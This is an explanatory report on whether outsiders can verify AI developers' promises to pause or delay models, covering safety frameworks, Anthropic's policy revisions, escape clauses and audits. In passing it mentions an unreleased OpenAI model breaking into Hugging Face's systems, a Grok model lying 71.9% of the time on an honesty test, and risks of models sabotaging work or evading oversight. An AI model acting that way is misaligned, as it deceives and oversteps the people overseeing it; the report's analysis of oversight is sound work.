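# Can outsiders verify AI developers' promises to pause or delay models over safety?

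## What have AI developers promised, and what would an outsider need to check?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made various promises to hold back a model if it proves too dangerous. A pause commitment is a promise to stop or delay training, internal use or release until stated safeguards are in place. Safeguards protect against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents and a locked-down server that keeps thieves away from the model. Most pause commitments appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which protections different model capabilities require.

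OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that the company had no model at the highest level of danger it had defined. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced one in September 2026, and six developers have since agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. Developers' promises to pause or delay models over safety now apply to real models, and each company holds most of the evidence about whether it keeps its promises. Verification means establishing that a developer kept its promise, using evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone.

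### If-then commitments

Most of these promises are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the general pattern in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. X is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which a developer says it will act.

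Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on biological or chemical weapons. The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do that for a novice, the developer may offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy or even store the model until it can. A company that may not store the finished model has to stop training before it has made one, and Karnofsky accepts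 that this likely means pausing when warning signs appear.

This kind of conditional promise is politically attractive. People who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can both sign it, because the most burdensome requirements apply only if the capability appears. But the conditions rely on terms that can't be measured directly. Karnofsky's weapon-maker needs a "substantial chance" of success. OpenAI's threshold for roughly the same danger is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it is a model able to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The closest test would be to give novices a model and see whether they build a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers rely on easier stand-in tests and try to leave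 a margin for error. Under both company policies, someone who works for the developer decides what the results show.

### Four kinds of holding back

"Pause" can refer to at least four different promises, and a developer that keeps one may have broken another or never made it.

Stopping training is the most drastic of the three measures. The model stops becoming more capable, and the company has to use its most expensive computers for other work or leave them idle. Limiting internal deployment allows training to continue but restricts how the developer uses the model for its own work, before or without public release. Delaying release keeps the model from customers while the company continues to train it and use it internally.

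Releasing a model to only a few users differs from the other promises because it is as much a safeguard as a pause. OpenAI lists "trust-based access", which means giving the model only to people who will not use it for harm, among the protections that can justify a deployment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its own governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

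Which of these promises matters depends on where the harm would come from. If the danger is a malicious customer with a home laboratory, delaying release addresses it, provided nobody steals the weights. If the danger is a model that escapes its test environment or speeds up the development of even more capable models, the harm could occur without any customer, so delaying release removes little of the risk if the company still uses the model heavily in-house. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's controls in November 2026, makes a similar distinction, with separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A statement that a company "paused the model" could refer to any of these, so a reader needs to check which one it means.

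### From the White House to Seoul

The earliest joint promises, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, did not require companies to pause or withhold a model. Companies promised to use teams of mock attackers (red-teaming) to test whether their models could do dangerous things, such as help with weapons or copy themselves. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights against theft and to publish a report with each significant new public release. A company could find something alarming in its tests, describe it in the report, and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

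Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and set protections for each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. OpenAI's early framework was similar. It scored models from "low" to "critical" after safeguards, and allowed deployment only at "medium" or below and further development only at "high" or below. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was looser because it let the company add protocols instead of pausing. If a model reached a warning level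 before protections were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols".

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies jointly committed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks, according to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea. The companies included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would deem a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below them.

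This is still the broadest pause commitment that developers have made, and on paper one of the strongest, because it covers development as well as release. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, so the sixteen signatories agreed to the same wording but are bound to different things. A company that hasn't yet written its framework isn't bound to anything definite.

Anyone can at least check whether a company has published a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covered the twelve developers with published policies in December 2025. These include ten of the sixteen original signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. By METR's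 count, they had published no thresholds for their models, although they had agreed to do so before a summit in France in early 2025.

### What the current frameworks promise about stopping

OpenAI's promise is the most explicit among the largest developers. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This condition only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, not build them, though the framework elsewhere also requires sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI later applied this version's Critical threshold to its model Astra. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios'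 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under version 3.1 of its safety framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind can release a model externally only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The same condition applies to high-risk internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research or evade human oversight. Further development depends only on how well the company secures the model's weights, and it may consider its security adequate if, for instance, it matches what other developers provide for similar models. The company could therefore keep training a well-secured model without any deployment safeguards, but a poorly secured one would fail the test for further training, which is presumably why METR counted the previous version among the policies with conditions for halting development.

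Meta's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has the bluntest wording of the group. If a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta writes, "we will stop development". METR recorded conditions under which xAI would halt deployment, but none under which it would halt development.

Of the twelve policies, METR found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies differ more than these counts suggest, because METR counts Meta's flat "we will stop" the same as Google DeepMind's security test.

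Some of the frameworks also make the promise depend on rivals. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It would first have to rigorously confirm this, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers the protections on other companies' models when deciding whether the risk it adds is acceptable. Both clauses seem reasonable, since one company's restraint does less good if a rival offers the same capability, but they give outsiders more to check. To tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, an outsider may need to know what a competitor released and how well the competitor protected it.

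The promises also differ in legal force. Nearly all the pause commitments above are voluntary, and bind a developer through its reputation and its own internal rules. A contractual promise gives a specific party, such as a customer or a government agency, the right to enforce it. A statutory promise is one that a law turns into a duty. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. A company can make more than one kind of promise. OpenAI (2026) addressed the new legal requirements in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law.

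### The four links of a pause commitment

To keep a clear promise to stop at a certain capability threshold, a developer has to do four things in order: measure the capability, declare that the threshold has been crossed, hold the model back, and resume only once the safeguards exist.

OpenAI's framework shows roughly how the early part runs inside a company. Staff put a model through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. The committee weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so a high score doesn't trigger anything automatically. The committee may decide that the threshold was crossed, that it wasn't, or that deeper study is needed. It then judges the safeguards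 and sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it. A committee of the board oversees the process. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask outside experts for their opinions.

All of this may be sensible, but everyone with a vote belongs to the company. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) objected to the same arrangement at Google. They welcomed Google's disclosure that one of its Gemini models was close to a threshold for cyberattacks, but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do about it.

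| Link | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer measures the capability | Test results, with the date, the exact version of the model, and the effort that went into drawing out its full ability | The developer; outside testers, for any tests they ran themselves |
| The developer declares the threshold crossed | The internal report on the tests, the decision with its reasons, and any dissent | The developer's safety committee, executives and board |
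| The developer holds the model back | For training, logs of runs and computer use; for internal deployment, records of who and what used the model; for limited release, the list of users; for public release, the date | The developer for nearly all of it; the chosen users for a limited release; everybody for a public one |
| Work resumes only once the safeguards exist | Tests of the finished safeguards, with dates earlier than the restart, and the log of the restart itself | The developer; outside testers, for any safeguards they attacked themselves |

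Public release is the only event in the table that an outsider can see without help. Training, internal deployment and the restart of a paused run all happen on private computers, and outsiders learn of a release to a few testers only if the developer or a tester discloses it. A public release proves that the developer is no longer holding the model back, but the lack of one is little evidence of a safety delay, because a company may withhold a model for many other reasons.

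The order of the links also matters, because a failure at an early link keeps the later ones from applying. If a developer tests a model half-heartedly and it scores low, nobody declares a threshold crossed, so no duty to hold back arises and there is no restart to inspect. The company has kept its promise as literally written, and an outsider who watched only for forbidden training runs would find none. Evidence about the quality of the testing is therefore worth at least as much as evidence about the pause.

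The events of summer 2026 show all four links. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Another of its unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training met the new security requirements and went ahead, but many other workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. On 1 September the company declared the Critical threshold met. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers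 should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier, and said the company was still working on the framework for this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by 23 October, described how the company was resuming frontier training behind stronger defences.

OpenAI deserves credit for giving such an unusually full account of a pause, but all of it comes from OpenAI. In April 2025, the company promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. To check whether it kept that promise, an outsider would need to know what safeguards it had specified by which date, which Astra runs continued in the meantime, and whether a model that "may meet" the threshold already counts as meeting it. OpenAI holds the records needed to answer the first two questions, and it wrote the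 sentence that governs the third.

### Procedure, judgement and safety

An outsider might check whether a developer followed its procedure, whether its judgement was sound, or whether the model is safe. People who call for outside checks can mean any of these, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

Some lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, recorded in its version history (Anthropic, 2026), are easier for outsiders to check than others. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anyone with the dates could confirm this breach of procedure, which probably made no difference to safety. Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step before answering. This lapse is more serious, because weak tests can place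 a model below a threshold that it has actually crossed. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. To assess that judgement, an outsider would need to see the tests and know the field.

Anthropic's current policy provides for two separate kinds of outside review. About once a year, the company is to commission a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it even if its risk assessments were poor. Outside reviewers may also read Anthropic's Risk Reports, which periodically assess the overall risk from its models and exist in a full private version and a redacted public one. These reviewers are to comment publicly on whether the information is sufficient, how strong the reasoning is, and where they disagree. Anthropic commits to arranging this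 second kind of review only in certain circumstances, and describes the practice as an experiment.

Neither exercise establishes that a model is safe. A developer can follow every step, reason well from its evidence, and still release something dangerous because the tests missed an ability that users later find. OpenAI itself treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and Google DeepMind warns that its risk assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A developer can also break its promise without hurting anyone, by skipping its tests and releasing a model that turns out to be harmless. An outsider who looked only for harm would miss that breach.

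## Can a promise be checked if the developer can rewrite it?

To check whether a developer kept its promise, outsiders have to compare its conduct with a written commitment that the developer can usually change. A developer that is about to miss one of its own requirements can build the missing safeguard, hold the model back, or amend the requirement. If it amends the requirement before missing it, there is no broken promise for outsiders to find, however closely they watch.

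Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for studying this problem because it is the oldest safety framework and Anthropic keeps the text of every version online. Anthropic lists nine, with effective dates from September 2023 to July 2026.

### The early commitment and its footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

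A footnote to the commitment contained an exception for competitors, which GovAI calls an "escape clause". The 2023 exception was very narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself would help in the defence. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer was on track to imminently pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

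An outsider would probably have recognised the emergency described in 2023. The 2024 exception relied on a forecast about a rival's unfinished model and a comparison of two companies' protections, so Anthropic could have invoked it on evidence nobody else had seen.

The 2024 revision also replaced some numbers with judgements. The first version had called for Anthropic to use 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities, and to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how further scaling would affect the results. This made the policy harder to check, because anyone with the company's records could have calculated whether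 it met the 1% figure, while it takes an expert to judge whether testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would. Anthropic argued that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer. Both points are fair, and the looser wording may have produced better tests.

### A security standard narrowed just before it applied

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed little except a footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, the level of protection against theft that Anthropic required for models above certain thresholds. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the company no longer had to defend against a skilled engineer who decided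 to steal the weights for private reasons.

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 shortly afterwards and later confirmed that it had activated ASL-3 safeguards in the same month. The company therefore narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the model's protections) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that automate AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft. This reasoning is plausible, though a thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. But the argument didn't depend on anything specific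 to May 2025, so Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard the previous autumn.

An outsider can establish the date of the change, the words that changed and the stated reasons, but not whether Anthropic's security would have met the old wording. If it would have, the amendment was routine; otherwise, it spared the company a choice between delaying a model and breaking its policy. An outsider would need internal security assessments from that month to tell which.

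### What version 3.0 replaced the promise with

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists both for each capability threshold.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry is widest for the most dangerous models. For a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team to make novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to share recommendations on early detection with policymakers. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophe with such a model. That would probably require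 security at about Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, a level meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to carry out even its own, more modest plans.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. The rewrite removed the threshold two weeks later.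 However, Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its later frontier models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The public therefore still got much of the analysis that an affirmative case would have contained, although the requirement to write one was gone.

Version 3.0 replaced the old commitments with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", and it publicly grades its own progress. It also promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company can't reach it.

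The Roadmap has been fairly easy to follow because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such flaws. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Readers can confirm that the company didn't move the date or soften the goal, but Anthropic itself made the comparison that is supposed to show it succeeded.

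Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report assessing the risk from all its public models, plus any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk, and acknowledge any model that poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. It must also list noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report and any missed Roadmap goals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve each report. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. The trustees are separate from management and elect members of the board.

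This gives outsiders more to read than the old policy did, but fewer ways to find a breach. A company that had promised to pause would have broken that promise by carrying on, but version 3.0 allows it to carry on even when it rates the risk as high, provided it publishes that rating in a report and explains its reasons.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must arrange a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic judges that it could do the work of large teams of leading researchers, or enormously speed up that work, in fields such as weapons development or AI. In practice, the company tests this only for AI research. The public version is significantly redacted if its readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report's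 conclusions.

Anthropic makes both decisions. The second is slightly more open, since the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can make it, and employees who have read the full report can complain. But a dangerous model that isn't especially good at AI research never triggers a compulsory review, however much of the report Anthropic redacts.

Once a review starts, the terms are good. The reviewer sees a nearly complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish criticism of the company's conduct as long as it reveals no confidential information. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any matter to a disagreement. When Anthropic released version 3.0, it said that its current models did not yet require such a review, but that it was already running pilots.

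### Delay promises that depend on rivals

Two promises to delay survive in Appendix A of version 3.0, and both concern highly capable models.

The first applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

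The second applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall protection, as far as it can tell, and delay until it can. (A third clause promises a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a rival runs at similar cost, but doesn't necessarily require a delay.)

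Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and has no strong safety argument for it. It must wait if every rival is years behind, or if three rivals have similar models and all have shown that theirs are safe. But suppose two rivals have shown this and a third, secretive company might be six months from a similar model. Because of that one company, neither promise applies, since Anthropic can't say that nobody else is close or that everybody close is safe.

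Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and hopes that companies will invest in clear demonstrations of their safety. This gives rivals some reason to be open, but the promise is still almost impossible for outsiders to check. They would have to know how advanced several companies' unreleased models were, how well each company protected them, and how much of this Anthropic knew at the time. The appendix also doesn't require Anthropic to announce which scenario it thinks it is in.

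### Four more revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again twice in April 2026, then in May and July. Some of these changes strengthened outside checks. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an external review of any Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers, though the review may be private. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of every redaction. But version 3.4 also weakened another check. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted reports, so they could object to excessive redaction. Now Anthropic need only show the full text to 200 employees, and gives the others a minimally redacted copy.

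Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel biological weapons easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. The threshold now covers harm comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than only harm far beyond it. But the model must now be able to replace a scarce world-leading specialist in designing and deploying the weapon from start to finish, whereas previously it only had to help significantly.

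The threshold for automated AI research matters most for verification because it determines whether a model counts as highly capable. The compulsory external review and the two delay promises therefore depend on its wording. GovAI describes the old thresholds, and the 2026 wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and from versions 3.0 and 3.4 of the same policy.

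| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Two levels: a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic; a model that can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or AI progress at double the rate expected without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation, on a trend that could lead to further acceleration |
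| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI gave significant help, on a trend that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

The last change can make the threshold much harder to meet. Anthropic measures progress by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms, and "double the rate" means two years' progress in one. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold each year, doubling the rate means growing 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Now suppose that growth would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI help, and that AI tools keep it at 9-fold. Two years at the slower rate would also produce 9-fold growth, so the company has doubled the rate it would otherwise expect and meets this part of the version 3.1 threshold. Version 3.4 would also require 81-fold growth.

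Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI only offsets a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect steady progress to continue. The company added that the threshold, which it had tried to define three times in five months, "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, Anthropic was raising the threshold for its own obligations as its models approached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

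Anthropic declared the threshold met even under the harder wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid ever crossing it.

But it is unclear what the declaration triggers. Most of the threshold now describes a rate of progress, while the review rule applies to a model. According to Zinner, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that this model had not met the threshold. A Risk Report might therefore cover no highly capable model even though the company has met the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that no review is due. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides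 such questions of interpretation. METR's review shows that Anthropic will sometimes share a private report with outsiders before declaring the threshold met, but outsiders can't make it do so again.

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, but it may be replaced soon. A news briefing, Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), reported that the company's filing of 2 November also warned that it might rewrite the policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes plans for an additional framework on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance.

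### Was Anthropic right to drop the commitment?

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to the world depends on every developer, so if one company pauses and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that some of the old requirements might be impossible for a single company to meet. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to make compliance easy, but judged that this would defeat their purpose.

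The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this mostly failed. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, governments moved slowly.

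Anthropic also argued, according to GovAI, that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Withholding that declaration would have misled outsiders about the risk. If Anthropic is right, a strict promise can damage the evidence that people need to check it. The November declaration fits this account, since Anthropic announced that it had met a major threshold when doing so had relatively minor consequences for the company. But this one case can't show what it would have done under the old rules.

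GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but later warmed to it. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. They doubt that a report disclosing high risk will have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new information on internal models. They still object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. It could have made unilateral commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable deployments.

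Other critics object that Anthropic had led them to believe the commitment was binding. GovAI largely agrees, and thinks Anthropic gave that impression despite the escape clause and failed to correct it. The text mostly supports the critics. The first sentence used the word "commitment" and the exception was in a footnote. The company's current change log still describes the 2024 version as keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anyone who relied on the old wording has good reason to ask how long the new wording will last.

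Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly since version 3.1 that the company remains free to pause, and under the current text it would "strongly consider" pausing even when Appendix A doesn't require it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow it down and says the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. At the end of November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model to improve security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company can hold back without a binding promise, but if it promises only to consider pausing, nobody could ever catch it breaking that promise.

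### OpenAI's version of the escape clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework starts from a high level of safeguards, which OpenAI may lower if a less careful rival releases a model. Anthropic has abandoned that approach. It now starts from a lower level and promises to do more if it is clearly ahead or if its rivals do more.

On paper, OpenAI's clause is easier to check than either of Anthropic's. It depends on a rival's release, which is public, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception depended on what a rival was about to achieve. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, so outsiders will know it has used the clause if it follows its own rule. They would still have to take its word that overall risk had not meaningfully risen, and they might struggle to confirm that its remaining safeguards were stronger than the rival's.

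The clause could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. If one developer releases a High-capability model with weak safeguards, the clause lets OpenAI weaken its own, as long as they stay a little stronger than that developer's. A third company with a similar rule could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify reducing its own. Overall protection would fall even though each company had followed its policy. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework may change this clause too.

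### What makes a revision checkable

At a minimum, a developer needs to keep dated versions of its promise available, because outsiders have to judge a decision against the wording in force when the company made that decision. Anthropic does this well. Its archive of Roadmap goals is even better because it shows the original goal and its deadline next to the result.

A record of changes saves readers from comparing versions by hand and makes it harder for a company to remove something quietly. Anthropic provides a redline, a copy with every change marked, for version 2.2 and for each version since 3.1. It lists none for version 3.0, by far the largest revision. The change log only calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post. GovAI had to compare the texts itself. It found that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation,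 along with references to cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to pause training on Astra six months later. Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

The weakest point is notice, because Anthropic only has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. It can therefore lawfully rewrite a requirement and rely on the new wording the same day. Thirty days' notice of version 2.2 would have given outsiders time to ask whether the company's security met the old standard before Claude Opus 4 came out. A developer could also keep the old wording in force for any model it has already begun to test. Urgent corrections might need an exception, but the company could announce each one and give its reasons.

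Finally, someone other than the people who have to meet a requirement should approve changes to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, although the Trust has had a veto over the choice of external reviewers since April 2026.

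## What can be checked from public documents alone?

An outsider can compare a company's dated promise with what the company published about a later model. The comparison is easiest when the promise contains a number. In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later, xAI released its model Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

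Gallagher described the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answered that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. Outsiders can debate that exception without anything from inside xAI. The company's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

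Few promises are easy to check from public documents alone. A promise to publish a report is one of the easier ones, because publishing is all the developer has to do. If the report is missing on the day it is due, the developer has broken its promise, whatever its reasons. A promise to test before release is harder to check. A developer can list its results in a system card, the document on testing and safeguards that it publishes with a model, but readers rely on the developer to say when it ran the tests, which version it tested and how hard the testers tried.

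Public documents are nearly useless for checking a promise to secure a model's weights. A company can describe its defences, but readers can't test them, and a full description would help a thief. A company that stops training has even less to show, since it can publish only a statement that it has stopped.

### Scoring sixteen companies on their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this method systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

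Two of the researchers scored every case independently, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two scorers agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6%. In the other 117, they disagreed about whether public documents showed that the company had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments and on how unevenly companies document their work.

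OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The average was 53%. Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights, and none got full marks.

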